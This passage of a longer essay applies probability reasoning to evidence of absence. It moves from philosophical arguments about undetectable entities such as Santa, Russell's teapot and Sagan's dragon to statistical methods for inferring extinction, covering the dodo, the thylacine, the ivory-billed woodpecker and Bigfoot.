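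A believer could instead start by giving 9 percent to the undetectable version and 1 percent to the detectable one, in which case a search that found nothing would lower the probability of existence only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. This is consistent, but the believer must have held that view before the search. The undetectable version also can't gain support from any sign of a gift-bringer, because it predicts that he never leaves one.

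Each excuse also makes the claim more specific. An invisible workshop is one kind of workshop, so it can't be more probable than a workshop of any kind. Licon also considers the objection that nobody could visit children all over the world in one night, and suggests that the gift-bringer might slow down time. Suppose that a gift-bringer has a 10 percent chance of existing, that one in ten possible gift-bringers would have an undetectable workshop, and that one in ten of those could slow down time. The probability that a gift-bringer with both features exists is then 0.1 percent. If we add that he never leaves a present that parents can't account for, and give that a one in ten chance too, the probability falls to 0.01 percent.

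An excuse makes the story fit the evidence better only by dropping the versions that fitted badly, and most of their probability goes to the rival view. In the Arctic example, the detectable version lost about 8.9 percentage points, of which roughly 8.8 went to there being no gift-bringer and only 0.1 to the undetectable version. People can easily think that excuses make the story safer, because each one removes an objection.

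### Presents under the tree

The presents that appear in the morning are hardly evidence for Saint Nicholas, though a child who believes in him may cite them. They would almost certainly be there whether he visited the house or he didn't exist and the parents bought them. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so the presents leave the odds of his existence essentially unchanged.

How strongly presents support the existence of Saint Nicholas depends on what the child knows. If the parents insist that they bought nothing, and the child has no reason to doubt them, presents seem unlikely without Saint Nicholas and are fair evidence for him. They stop being evidence once the child learns that parents pretend.

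Licon rightly notes that parents who buy presents haven't shown that they buy all of them, since the gift-bringer need only bring some. But if he leaves even one present in each house, adults in millions of homes should find a parcel that none of them bought. They would see it when the children opened it, without having to search. A few such parcels might escape notice because each parent thought the other had bought them, but that could hardly happen in every home, every year. The absence of such parcels is much stronger evidence against the gift-bringer than explorers' failure to find any trace of him in the Arctic.

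Licon prefers a different argument, which assumes that rewarding deserving children is essential to Santa. He cites the song in which Santa knows who has been bad or good. Naughty children may get presents from their parents, so their presents are not evidence either way. But if Santa existed, every good child would receive something. Millions of good children receive nothing, so Licon concludes that there is no Santa.

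Someone might object that Santas in shopping malls ask every child, good or bad, what they want. Licon answers that asking is not the same as delivering. Another possible objection is that Santa passes over some good children for reasons we can't understand. Licon replies that if Santa's motives are that mysterious, we can hardly say anything about him, including that he brings presents.

His argument is good against the Santa of the song but weaker against a gift-bringer who visits only certain countries, or only households that expect him. Many versions of the story are vague about whom he visits. The missing parcels are harder to explain away, because parcels should still turn up in the homes he is said to visit.

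### The teapot, the dragon and the gardener

Philosophers have invented several other things that nobody can detect, mostly for arguments about religion. The best known is the china teapot that Bertrand Russell imagined in *Is There a God?* (Russell, 1952), an article that the London magazine *Illustrated* commissioned but never printed. The teapot orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars and is too small for the most powerful telescopes to reveal. Russell wrote that nobody could disprove the claim, but that he would be talking nonsense if he said that nobody should therefore doubt it. He was answering people who expect sceptics to disprove religious teachings, because he thought believers ought to prove them.

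Russell made a stronger claim in a later letter, which Today in Science History dates to 1958 and *Bertrand Russell Quotes* reproduces. He wrote that nobody thinks the teapot likely enough to matter in practice, and that he considered the Christian God just as unlikely. In the essay he had discussed who has to give reasons, but here he was calling something very improbable, which needs some support. That support is easy to find for the teapot. Although no one had searched for it, people knew that teapots come from potteries and how they get from place to place, and in 1952 nobody had yet launched anything into orbit.

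The comparison with God is more controversial. Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, argues that two people who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the world, while a theist and an atheist can't, because the atheist has to hold that something other than God explains why the universe exists and is the way it is. Garvey also thinks the analogy assumes from the start that atheism is plausible. Even if these objections work for God, they don't help the case for the gift-bringer. People who deny that he exists also need another explanation for the presents, but they already have a good one.

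From the start, Russell described his teapot as too small to see. In *The Dragon In My Garage*, Sagan describes a claim that changes as the search goes on. He tells a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor sees only a ladder, some paint cans and an old tricycle, and Sagan says the dragon is invisible. The visitor proposes spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but Sagan says the dragon floats. An infrared sensor would not work because the fire gives off no heat, and spray paint would not stick because the dragon has no body. Sagan asks how this differs from having no dragon at all.

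Sagan allows that if footprints had formed in the flour as the visitor watched, even a firm sceptic would have had to accept that something was there. Sagan then imagines that many people report dragons, that footprints appear only when no sceptic is looking, and that one enthusiast shows a burnt finger. People can fake footprints and burn a finger in many ways, so this evidence is nearly as weak as presents under a tree.

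The philosopher Antony Flew drew a more radical conclusion from a similar story, adapted from one by John Wisdom. *Theology and Falsification*, a short paper by Flew that first appeared in an Oxford undergraduate journal in 1950, describes two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says that a gardener must look after it. They keep watch, put up an electrified fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but never detect anyone. The believer decides that the gardener is invisible and intangible, has no scent, makes no sound and feels no shocks. Flew calls this "death by a thousand qualifications".

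Flew thought the believer had ended up saying nothing, which is worse than saying something false. He argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, and so to deny whatever would count against it. A speaker who would let nothing count against a claim is therefore denying nothing and asserting nothing. Flew had in mind people who say that God loves us as a father loves his children and who, when a child dies of cancer, add that this love is "not a merely human love". He asked what would have to happen for them to admit that they were wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that religious utterances are not statements and express something more like a general attitude.

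Flew's view implies that it was a mistake to give the undetectable gift-bringer even 1 percent, because there is no claim there to be probable or improbable. That objection doesn't apply to the teapot, since we know what it would mean for it to be there, and a passing spacecraft could photograph it. The objection is stronger against a workshop that no observation could ever reveal. But we needn't decide whether such a claim means anything. If it does, we can give it a low prior. If it doesn't, we can delete its row from the table, and the failed search then lowers the probability of a gift-bringer to about 0.1 percent.

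### Is a lack of reasons a reason against?

Some philosophers think that having no good reason to believe in a thing is a good reason to think it doesn't exist. The philosopher of science N. R. Hanson argued this way about God. He drew a comparison with green goblins, saying that when people speak of a "proof" that goblins don't exist, they normally just mean that there is no good reason to think they do.

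*What's Wrong With God?* (1998), a conference paper about Hanson's argument, finds that he shifts between two positions. One is that people have examined all the reasons for believing in something and found them inadequate, as happened with phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning materials gave off. The other is that the idea was never worth examining, which is how adults treat Santa Claus. The difference matters because the second position relies entirely on a low prior probability, without the failed search for reasons that preceded the rejection of phlogiston.

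Michael Scriven also used Santa as an example, in *Primary Philosophy* (1966). According to a summary in Queensborough Community College's *Philosophy of Religion*, he distinguished claims that people can prove or disprove, claims with some evidence behind them, and "wholly unfounded" claims, which have no evidence or general considerations in their favour. He thought that we should disbelieve wholly unfounded claims rather than suspend judgment. He observed that adults simply realise there is not the slightest reason to believe in Santa, without trying to disprove his existence. But Scriven also said that Santa's supernatural powers go directly against the evidence. If so, adults have another reason to disbelieve, and the example doesn't show that a lack of support is enough by itself.

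Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that it can be enough under certain conditions. Let H be the claim, and let F be the fact that a person has not yet found a good argument for it. Let Yᵢ be the possibility that exactly i good arguments for H exist, whether or not anyone has found them. The conditions are:

- The person is not certain how many good arguments exist.
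- P(H | Yᵢ) never falls as i rises, so more good arguments never make H less probable.
- P(F | Yᵢ) never rises as i rises, so more good arguments never make it likelier that the person has found none.
- P(H | Yᵢ and F) = P(H | Yᵢ). If the person knew how many good arguments there were, failing to find them would reveal nothing more about H.

The person must also consider at least two different numbers of arguments possible, where the larger number makes H strictly more probable and finding nothing strictly less probable. Then P(H | F) < P(H), so failing to find a good argument lowers the probability of the claim.

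The probability calculation for a failed search for an animal also applies to a failed search for an argument. Suppose there is either one good argument for H or none, with equal probability. H is 80 percent probable if the argument exists and 20 percent probable if it doesn't, so its overall probability is 50 percent. A person who reads widely has a 60 percent chance of finding the argument if it exists. If they find nothing, the probability that it exists falls to about 29 percent, and the probability of H falls to about 37 percent. For someone who has hardly read anything, and had only a 5 percent chance of finding the argument, the probability of H falls only to about 49 percent.

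Eva and Hartmann discuss the obvious objection that a person who has found no good argument for God's existence may have found none against it either, in which case the same theorem would also count in God's favour. They agree that this severely restricts their argument, and that anyone who considers only one side will usually be ignoring relevant evidence. They think their argument can still work if a person has no beliefs about possible arguments against the claim, or if Hanson is right that an argument against a thing's existence is simply the observation that nobody has a good argument for it. The first exception seems weak, since a person could always get the desired answer by declining to think about the other side. Their argument is therefore most useful to people who already accept Hanson's view.

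The theorem also gives little reason to disbelieve in the undetectable workshop. If everyone is already certain that no good argument for the workshop exists, the first condition fails, and not finding one doesn't make the workshop less likely. Hanson and Scriven may well be right to disbelieve in such things, but they can't base their disbelief on the theorem.

Stephen Wykstra objected to a different argument about God by asking how likely we would be to find something if it were there. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that is terribly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies. Nobody can see any good that this suffering serves. Rowe took this as a reason to think that it serves none, and therefore as evidence against an all-powerful and perfectly good God. Wykstra (1984), in *The Humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, replied with a condition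 he called CORNEA, the "condition of reasonable epistemic access". *Evidential Arguments from Evil* explains that, under this condition, seeing no X entitles us to say that there appears to be no X only if we can reasonably believe that we would probably see X if it were there. If God's reasons would probably be invisible to us, our failure to see any is no sign that there are none.

This condition is close to the premise about rain on a tin roof, "I would probably have heard it". Justin McBrayer objects that it is too strict, because good evidence often fails it. For example, someone who posts a letter on Monday may reasonably believe by Friday that it has arrived, although everything would look the same to them if it had been lost. In *Foundations of skeptical theism*, Wykstra and Perrine defend the condition against McBrayer's main counterexample.

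However that dispute is resolved, Wykstra's condition makes more sense as a rule about when we may say "there appears to be none" than as a rule about what counts as evidence. None of the sixty expeditions in the mountains would have met it on its own, yet each failure was weak evidence of absence, and together they were strong evidence. The condition correctly implies that not seeing the undetectable workshop is no reason to think it isn't there. But this only removes one argument against the workshop and doesn't make its existence more probable.

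### Disbelief or suspended judgement

Suspending judgement means neither believing a claim nor believing that it is false. Sagan first recommended something like this when he said that an open-minded visitor might put the dragon "on hold" and return the Scottish verdict of "not proved". A few paragraphs later, he said the only sensible course was to reject the dragons tentatively and stay open to new data. He may have seen little difference between the two positions, but philosophers have argued about it at length.

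Flew himself came to favour a neutral starting point. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism*, he argued in 1984 that people should begin with no belief about God either way, much as a jury presumes innocence, and that whoever asserts God's existence must prove it. The same article rejects neutrality in some other cases. Nobody can disprove that invisible elves with sticky shoes cause gravity, but the article holds that even agnosticism about them would be unreasonable. McGinn, in *Irreligious Belief*, says much the same about Santa Claus and an undetectable dragon called Draggy. By contrast, Antony argues in *Where's The Evidence?* that disbelief needs evidence just as belief does.

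The philosopher Michael Martin tried to say exactly when disbelief is justified. As the Encyclopedia reports, in 1990 he listed five conditions that together are enough:

1. All the available evidence for the thing is inadequate.
2. The thing is of a kind that we could presume would leave adequate evidence if it existed.
3. Serious efforts to defeat that presumption have failed.
4. People have thoroughly examined the area where the evidence would appear.
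5. There are no acceptable reasons to believe in the thing because of the benefits of doing so.

The last condition is odd in a list about evidence. Russell remarked that belief in Father Christmas is useful in the nursery, but that no adult thinks this proves him real. The other conditions fit a gift-bringer who leaves presents that nobody bought, but not the undetectable gift-bringer or the gravity elves, which fail the second condition. Martin did not say that his conditions were the only grounds for disbelief, so the case against the elves has to rest on other grounds, most obviously their low prior probability.

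Even a very low prior may not justify disbelief. In *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, Graham Oppy gives the agnostic an argument from lotteries. Each ticket in a huge lottery has almost no chance of winning, but someone who believes that each one will lose has to conclude that no ticket will win, which is false. The agnostic can therefore say that a claim without evidence is very unlikely and still decline to believe that it is false. Oppy himself holds only that reasonable people may suspend judgement about God, which is a weaker position than that of agnostics who think everyone ought to.

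The lottery example is a good reason not to treat "very unlikely" as "certainly false". It is a weaker reason to suspend judgement about the gift-bringer, because some ticket has to win the lottery, while there may be no gift-bringer at all. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call a low probability. Someone who gives the undetectable gift-bringer a 1 percent chance can call this disbelief or a very doubtful agnosticism, and the choice won't change what they expect on Christmas morning.

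Suspending judgement can't mean giving every untestable claim an even chance. Suppose one believer says the gift-bringer's only workshop is at the North Pole, another says it is at the South Pole and a third says it is on the moon. All three say the workshop is undetectable, so nobody can test their claims. At most one claim is true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent, but giving each a 50 percent chance would bring the total to 150 percent. With a hundred such places, the average chance could not be more than 1 percent.

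Giving a claim an even chance of being true is reasonable when evidence supports those odds. If wolves live in about half the valleys of a region, someone who knows nothing more about one remote valley should suspend judgement about whether it has wolves. No comparable knowledge supports even odds that Saint Nicholas has an undetectable workshop, and much of what people know about buildings and reindeer counts against it. People can disbelieve in the workshop, as most adults do, and still be ready to reconsider if presents that nobody bought appear under the tree.

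## Sighting records of animals that vanished or were rediscovered

Nobody knows how often people would notice Saint Nicholas if he existed. For an animal that people used to see, past sightings provide a rough estimate. If people saw it every few years for half a century and then stopped seeing it, the old rate gives some idea of how many sightings there should have been since then if it had survived. Biologists use such records to judge whether a species is extinct, because hardly anyone witnesses the death of the last animal.

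Biologists long relied on rules of thumb, such as calling a species extinct after 50 years without a sighting. But 50 years without a sparrow sighting in London would be much stronger evidence that the birds were gone than the same gap would be for a rare deep-sea fish. In 1993 Andrew Solow, a statistician at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, published a test for extinction that accounts for how often people used to see the species.

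### Solow's test

Suppose people have kept records for T years and have n sightings, the last of them in year t. The test assumes that sightings are independent and that they come at a constant rate for as long as the species survives. If the species is still alive, each sighting was equally likely to fall at any time in the T years. The chance that a particular one fell within the first t years is then t/T, and the chance that all n of them did is

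p = (t/T)ⁿ

An animal might be sighted ten times in 50 years and then not at all for 20. If it had survived and was equally likely to be seen at any time in those 70 years, the chance that all ten sightings would fall in the first 50 is (50/70)¹⁰, or about 3.5 percent. That is below the usual 5 percent threshold for significant evidence of extinction. With only two sightings, the chance would be 51 percent, and 20 years without a sighting would be unremarkable.

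Smith and Solow, in *Missing and presumed lost*, apply the formula to the Caribbean monk seal, whose only modern sightings were in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. They measure from the first sighting, which leaves four sightings, all in the first 37 of the 96 years up to 2011. The result is (37/96)⁴, or 2.2 percent, and they say it is safe to conclude that the seal is extinct.

### Why 3.5 percent is not the chance of survival

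The 3.5 percent is the chance that the record would stop so early if the species were alive. People easily mistake it for the chance that the species is alive, given that the record stopped. Carlson, Bond and Burgio (2018), in *Estimating the extinction date of the thylacine with mixed certainty data*, call the same expression "the probability of persistence". To get the probability of survival, we also need a prior and the probability of the record if the species had died out.

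Solow worked out a Bayesian version of the test that supplies the missing piece. It assumes that we know nothing about the sighting rate in advance and that, if the species died out during the T years, every date was equally likely. The likelihood ratio in favour of survival is then

(n − 1)/((T/t)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)

For the ten sightings, this ratio is about 0.46. Someone who started from even odds should still give the species a 31 percent chance of being alive, about nine times the figure from the first formula. The evidence is this weak because the record is not very likely under extinction either. The species could have died out at any time in the 70 years, and the sightings rule out the first 50. After 50 years without a sighting instead of 20, the ratio falls to 0.018 and the probability of survival to 1.7 percent.

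For the monk seal, a prior of even odds leads to a 15 percent chance of survival, which is too high to safely call the animal extinct. But besides the five sighting dates, we know that seals come ashore to breed and that Caribbean beaches are busy, so a prior well below even odds seems reasonable.

### When the sighting rate changes

The constant sighting rate is an auxiliary assumption, and it is often false. Smith and Solow treat the rate as roughly proportional to the number of animals multiplied by search effort, which includes chance encounters. Either can change. A species usually dwindles before it goes extinct, so sightings become rarer while some animals are still alive.

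*Inferring extinction in a declining population* (Solow 1993) gives a test for when the sighting rate falls exponentially. Solow's example was the black-footed ferret in Wyoming. There were confirmed sightings in 28 separate months between 1972 and September 1984, then none for six years. If ferrets were still in the wild and the sighting rate was constant, the chance of a gap that long would be about 1 in 80,000. Allowing for a decline, Solow got 1 in 20. Biologists had taken the last known wild ferrets into captivity by 1987, so the species survived. For the monk seal, allowing for a decline raises the chance from 2.2 percent to 17 percent, although Smith and Solow see no sign of a decline in its few sightings before 1952.

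Solow also simulated how often his test would detect a real extinction. With 20 sightings and an extinction halfway through the record, the test succeeded 85 percent of the time if the sighting rate had fallen by about two fifths beforehand, but only 32 percent of the time if it had fallen by 86 percent. People learn little from not seeing an animal they rarely saw anyway, so, as Solow remarks, extinction is paradoxically easier to detect in a common species than in a rare one.

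Changes in search effort can also mislead. If everyone stops visiting a forest, sightings stop even if the animals are thriving, so we can't tell from the sighting dates alone whether the animals have disappeared.

### The dodo

The dodo, a flightless bird of about 23 kilograms, lived only on Mauritius in the Indian Ocean. Its last ten confirmed sightings were in 1598, 1601, 1602, 1607, 1611, 1628 (twice), 1631, 1638 and 1662. Seven of the ten were in the first half of that period, and the last came 24 years after the one before it, so the sighting rate may well have been falling.

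In 2003 David Roberts and Solow used a method that does not assume a constant rate of sightings. It relies on the mathematical result that the last few dates in a long record follow roughly the same statistical pattern whatever the rest of the record looks like. The estimated date of extinction is a sum of those last dates, weighted according to their spacing. When the final gaps are long, the estimate falls well after the last sighting. For the dodo, the estimate was 1690, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1669 to 1797. An escaped slave named Simon said he had seen a dodo in 1674, and adding his report moves the estimate only to 1700.

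Historians then found documents that might help test the estimate. National Geographic's *The dodo is dead long live the dodo* reports that hunters killed dodos for the governor of Mauritius in August 1673, and that his successor, Isaac Lamotius, mentioned living ones at least twelve times between 1685 and 1688. If Lamotius meant dodos, the estimate came within two years of the last record. But some historians think he meant the red rail, another bird that has since died out, in which case his notes are not evidence about the dodo. The estimate was also imprecise, since the interval around it covers 128 years.

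### The ivory-billed woodpecker and doubtful sightings

The ivory-billed woodpecker was a large bird of the swamp forests of the south-eastern United States. Ornithologists generally accept a 1944 sighting in Louisiana as the last certain one in the country, but people have kept reporting the bird. Biologists will conclude that it is alive if they count every report, but they may lose real sightings if they discard every doubtful one.

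Solow, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertain sightings and the extinction of the Ivory-Billed Woodpecker*, tried to avoid both mistakes. They assumed that genuine and false sightings occur independently and that only false ones continue after a species dies out. The record from 1897 to 2010, with 39 certain and 29 uncertain sightings, favoured extinction by a factor of 4.03. Starting from even odds, that gives an 80 percent chance that the bird is extinct. The most probable extinction dates clustered around 1944, 1952 and 1988, leaving the date uncertain by more than forty years.

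The answer also depends on how genuine but doubtful sightings arise. In 2014 Solow and Beet compared two models. In one, these sightings belong to the same stream as the certain ones, and in the other they form a separate stream. Faunalytics' *On Uncertain Sightings And Inference About Extinction* describes how the two models led to different conclusions about whether the woodpecker was extinct. To choose between them, a biologist has to know how people collected the reports.

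Nicholas Gotelli and colleagues, also in 2012, left out the doubtful reports and used the dates of 239 museum specimens, the last from 1932. They put the chance that the bird had survived until 2011 at less than 1 in 15,000, while the work of Solow and colleagues implied a 20 percent chance. The estimates differ largely because the two groups counted different things as evidence. Specimens are hard to misidentify, but ornithologists shot fewer rare birds as the century went on, which partly explains the lack of later specimens.

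Gotelli's group had a second argument, which does not depend on the dates of old records. Teams had searched several swamps after a claimed rediscovery and counted every bird they met. At the Congaree River in South Carolina, they counted about 15,500 birds of 56 species and met every species more than once. If many species were still undetected, some of the 56 should have turned up only once. This method estimates detection probability from the search itself. A wary woodpecker might still be harder to find than the other birds there, so the argument is good but not conclusive.

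The claimed rediscovery of the ivory-billed woodpecker in 2005 rested on a brief sighting and a pixelated image. According to *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds*, the claim led officials to commit resources to recovery plans, after which other experts questioned the evidence and extensive searches found nothing more. In 2021 the US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed declaring the bird extinct. In October 2023 it removed 21 other species from the endangered list because of extinction, but postponed its decision on the woodpecker.

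### The thylacine

The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was a striped, wolf-like marsupial. It died out on the Australian mainland two or three thousand years ago and survived in Tasmania, where the government paid people to kill it from 1888 to 1909. The last captive animal died in Hobart on 7 September 1936. Carlson and colleagues date the last confirmed wild specimen to 1937, but people still report sightings.

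Carlson and colleagues applied eight methods to the sighting record from 1900 to 2016. Seven dated the extinction to between 1938 and 1945. The eighth gave 1956. It uses only the one-year gap between the last two sightings, and treats survival as implausible once twenty times that gap has passed since the second-last sighting. The main model, which allows for false reports, favoured extinction by a factor of about 61 trillion.

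That factor shouldn't be taken literally, because the chance that the model is wrong is much larger than 1 in 61 trillion. The sixty expeditions had the same problem, since they might all have looked in the wrong place. Solow's constant-rate test, for example, gave a date of 1941, only four years after the last specimen, because 35 of the 38 years up to 1937 had produced physical evidence, which made a sudden silence look very surprising. But Tasmania began to protect the thylacine in 1936, so anyone who killed one after that had a good reason to keep quiet.

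The ecologist Barry Brook and his colleagues raised this objection in 2018. In *Reevaluating sighting models and moving beyond them*, Carlson, Bond and Burgio (2018) accepted that some genuine sightings after 1936 might have gone unreported or been classed as doubtful. They replied that nobody has had much reason to hide a thylacine in recent decades, because finding one would make them famous. This is a good argument that the thylacine isn't alive today, but a weaker argument that it was already extinct by 1950.

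Brook told IFLScience, in *Scientists get sassy over the supposed extinction date of the Tasmanian tiger*, that the species probably died out well after 1940, perhaps in the 1960s. In 2023 his group published a larger study of 1,237 reports from Tasmania since 1910. According to the University of Tasmania's *New study reveals that the Tasmanian tiger might have survived to 1980s*, the study found that thylacines probably went extinct between the 1940s and the 1970s, though possibly as late as the early 2000s, with a very small chance that some are still alive in the remote south-west.

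The later extinction dates depend heavily on unconfirmed reports. *A fast re-sampling method for using reliability ratings of sightings* describes a method in which assessors rate how reliable each report is. A computer then draws many random selections of reports, using each report's rating as its chance of being included, and estimates an extinction date from each selection.

Suppose that people make 100 reports after the last thylacine has died, and that assessors give each a 5 percent chance of being genuine. Even with such low ratings, 99.4 percent of the random selections will include at least one of these false reports, and so will have a thylacine alive after the species died out. The calculation treats the reports as independent, but they may all be wrong for the same reason. Solow objected in 2023 that the method gives extinction dates that are too late when the ratings are high.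 Brook's group answered that the method only prepares data for other methods, but the problem remains because those methods use the same ratings. *Are extinction opinions extinct?* recommends classing sightings as certain or uncertain, without finer scores from experts.

The geneticist Andrew Pask, who hopes to recreate the thylacine from its DNA, made a simpler criticism in Live Science's *Long-extinct Tasmanian tiger may still be alive and prowling the wilderness*. From a distance, a thylacine looks much like a dog, and no reported sighting has led to a dead animal or a clear picture. He accepts that a few thylacines may have survived past 1936.

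Some reports are harder to dismiss. In 1982 Hans Naarding, a wildlife officer, reported seeing a thylacine at night by torchlight. Brook says in Australian Geographic that Naarding knew Tasmanian wildlife and was unlikely to be mistaken. Rangers searched the region for a year and found nothing. That failed search lowers the probability that he was right, though one animal passing through might have left little to find.

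The best evidence about the doubtful reports comes from the mainland. In the yearly record that Carlson and colleagues compiled, the entry for every year from 1990 to 1998 is from Western Australia, where thylacines had been gone for at least two thousand years. Unless thylacines survived there after all, people can evidently report seeing an absent animal year after year. Carlson and colleagues likewise expect blurry photographs whether or not the species survives, so the likelihood ratio of one more blurry photograph is close to 1.

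### How long officials wait

Scott, Ramsey and colleagues, in *When is an “Extinct” Species Really Extinct?*, note that the criteria for declaring a species extinct tend to be arbitrary or vague. Philipp (2026), in *Declaring a Bird Extinct*, found that for 13 birds, the median gap between the last documented record and the formal declaration of extinction was 36 years, and the longest was 124. The sample came from the birds covered by a bird-history website, so the median for all birds may differ. A long wait can be sensible even when extinction is probable, because a species declared extinct may lose its protection.

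Sometimes a much shorter gap in sightings is enough to suggest that a species is gone from the wild. The ʻakikiki is a small forest bird found only on the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi. Maui Now's *New research links avian malaria to loss of ʻakikiki in the wild* (2026) reports that the last known wild bird, nicknamed Pakele, was last seen on 29 August 2025. By November 2026 biologists believed that the species was extinct in the wild. Fourteen months without a sighting was enough because they were watching for a bird they knew individually, on one island, and they knew that malaria was killing the species. The same gap would mean little for a bird that people saw only by chance every few years.

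### Animals that came back

The coelacanth is a well-known example of an animal wrongly presumed extinct. Scientists knew this fish only from fossils, the youngest about 66 million years old, until a trawler caught a living one off South Africa in 1938. Coelacanths can grow to nearly two metres, but they live in deep water, usually below 100 metres, and no scientist was looking for them before 1938. Fishermen in the Comoro Islands were already catching them occasionally.

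Because fossils are so rare, the long gap in the fossil record was only weak evidence of extinction. Scientists reasonably thought the fish was extinct, but they were guessing about a place that nobody had searched.

The Bermuda petrel was missing for about 330 years, from the 1620s until 1951, when naturalists found a few pairs nesting on rocky islets. The bird was easy to overlook, even around a small island with plenty of people, because it spends most of its life over the open ocean and comes ashore at night to nest in burrows.

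The night parrot is a small, nocturnal bird that lives in inland Australia, one of the emptiest parts of the continent. It went unrecorded from 1912 to 1979, according to Carlson and colleagues. Discover Wildlife's *The thylacine became extinct in the 1960s... or did it?* describes the sensation when photographs of living birds came out in 2015.

In these three cases, few people had searched the right places thoroughly. A snail from the Seychelles is a more troubling case. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* reports that nobody found a living snail or a fresh shell after 1997, even in exhaustive surveys for the species in 2005 and 2006, until it reappeared in 2014. The surveys must have been less likely to detect the species than they seemed, which is easier to imagine for a snail than for a seal.

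Rediscovery is common among mammals too. Diana Fisher and Simon Blomberg counted 187 mammal species that had gone missing since 1500 and found that 67 of them, or 36 percent, had since been rediscovered. Many of the rediscovered species were small, and species that had lost their habitat were more likely to be wrongly thought extinct than species that had been heavily hunted. A biologist who knows only that a mammal is missing should therefore not be very confident that it is extinct. For the thylacine, which was large and heavily hunted, and which many people have looked for since, 36 percent is too high an estimate of the chance of rediscovery.

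### Large land mammals new to science

Zoologists did not learn of some large land mammals until the twentieth century. The okapi, a forest relative of the giraffe from Central Africa, received its scientific name in 1901. In the 1970s zoologists found that the Chacoan peccary, a pig-like animal they had known only from fossils, was alive in Paraguay. In 1992 they learned of the saola, a long-horned relative of cattle in Vietnam that weighs 80 kilograms or more. Worldwide, there has been roughly one such find every ten or twenty years since 1900, though the count depends on how large and how distinct an animal has to be to qualify.

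So the idea of a large mammal unknown to science is not absurd. But none of these three animals came from North America, and local hunters already knew all of them. Skins, skulls or horns from the hunters helped convince zoologists, who did not have to rely on reported sightings.

Scientists named a new species of great ape in 2017, the Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra, of which fewer than 800 remain. This offers only limited support for Bigfoot, because zoologists already knew that orangutans lived in those forests. They used a skeleton and DNA to establish that the animals were a separate species.

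### Applying these methods to Bigfoot

We cannot use Solow's test to determine whether Bigfoot exists. If we count only certain sightings, the number of sightings, n, is zero, and any fraction to the power of zero is 1. This result means that the silence is no surprise, because there is no old sighting rate to compare it with. If we count every report as certain, the latest is always recent, so there is no silence to explain. Carlson and colleagues found the same problem with the thylacine. When they treated every report as genuine, all the simpler methods indicated that it was alive.

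These methods assume that the animal once existed. Everyone agrees that there were thylacines in 1930, and the dispute is about when the last one died. Even the coelacanth had left fossils. With Bigfoot the question is whether the animal ever existed, so the prior probability that it did has to come from another source. The figure of 36 percent for rediscovered mammals can't supply it either, because it describes species that zoologists had already identified.

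The reasoning about rates still applies. When a population is small, each year without a sighting is weaker evidence of absence, as Solow found with declining species, but those years still count unless people have almost no chance of meeting the animals. The Australian reports show that people can keep steadily reporting sightings of an animal that isn't there.

We don't know how often a real Bigfoot population would produce evidence, but the thylacine gives a rough idea. Tasmania is about the size of West Virginia, and even in the species' last decades there, people captured or killed at least one thylacine almost every year. They were often trying to, but hardly anyone tries to capture or kill a Bigfoot, so the Tasmanian rate is probably too high. Bears would be a better comparison because they live and die in the forests where people report Bigfoot.

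## Bigfoot's missing physical traces

Sykes, Mullis and colleagues (2014) note in *Genetic analysis of hair samples attributed to yeti* that nobody has authenticated a body or recent fossil of Bigfoot or any similar creature. How much this counts against Bigfoot's existence depends on how many bodies a real population would have left where people could find them. Large mammals also shed hair, leave droppings and walk past the automatic cameras that biologists fix to trees. Nobody can measure how often Bigfoot does these things, but biologists have measured how often rare mammals do, in some cases in the forests where Bigfoot is said to live.

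### What rare mammals leave behind

Between 2018 and 2022, crews removed about 41,000 animal carcasses from Washington's state highways, according to the state transportation department's web page *Wildlife habitat connectivity*. More than half were deer, but crews also found 81 moose, 62 bobcats and 20 cougars. Many animals die away from the road, so the actual number of collisions with large animals may be around three times the number recorded.

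The Mountain Lion Foundation's *Cougars in Washington* cites the state's estimate of around 2,000 cougars and adds that there may be as few as 1,200. If there are 2,000, crews record one road kill a year for every 500 cougars.

Wolverines, stocky relatives of the weasel that weigh up to 44 pounds, are much rarer. According to *Gulo gulo luscus*, the state wildlife department's profile of the species, probably fewer than 25 live in the Cascade Range. Yet people recorded at least three dead wolverines on Washington roads in the same five years, or about one a year for every 40 animals. That rate is very rough because it is based on three carcasses. Wolverines may also cross more roads than most animals, since one can range over hundreds of square miles.

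Roadkill is sometimes the first proof that an animal is present in an area. In April 2015 a vehicle killed a wolf on Interstate 90, west of the Cascades. In The Daily Herald's *Wolf killed by vehicle in western Washington*, a state official said that people had reported plenty of wolves there but his agency had been unable to verify any. Defenders of Wildlife's *First Washington Wolf Goes West* (2015) called it the first gray wolf known to have travelled that far west in the state since settlers largely wiped wolves out by the early 1900s. Bigfoot believers could fairly cite this case, because some of the unverified sightings may well have been right. But it differs from the Bigfoot case because people already knew that wolves existed, and a body was found.

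Cameras can find very rare animals, but it takes time. Long, MacKay and colleagues (2024), in *An overwinter protocol for detecting wolverines and other carnivores at camera traps*, describe stations in Washington's North Cascades where a device dripped scent onto a cow bone in front of a camera. Over two winters, wolverines visited 18 of the 37 working stations, with about one visit every 260 camera-days. The first visit to a station came after 177 days on average, so a short survey would have missed many of these visits. In earlier summer surveys, where people refreshed the scent by hand, wolverines appeared at only 4 of 80 stations, about once every 1,300 camera-days. Most of the winter stations were in places wolverines were known to use, so cameras placed at random would detect them less often.

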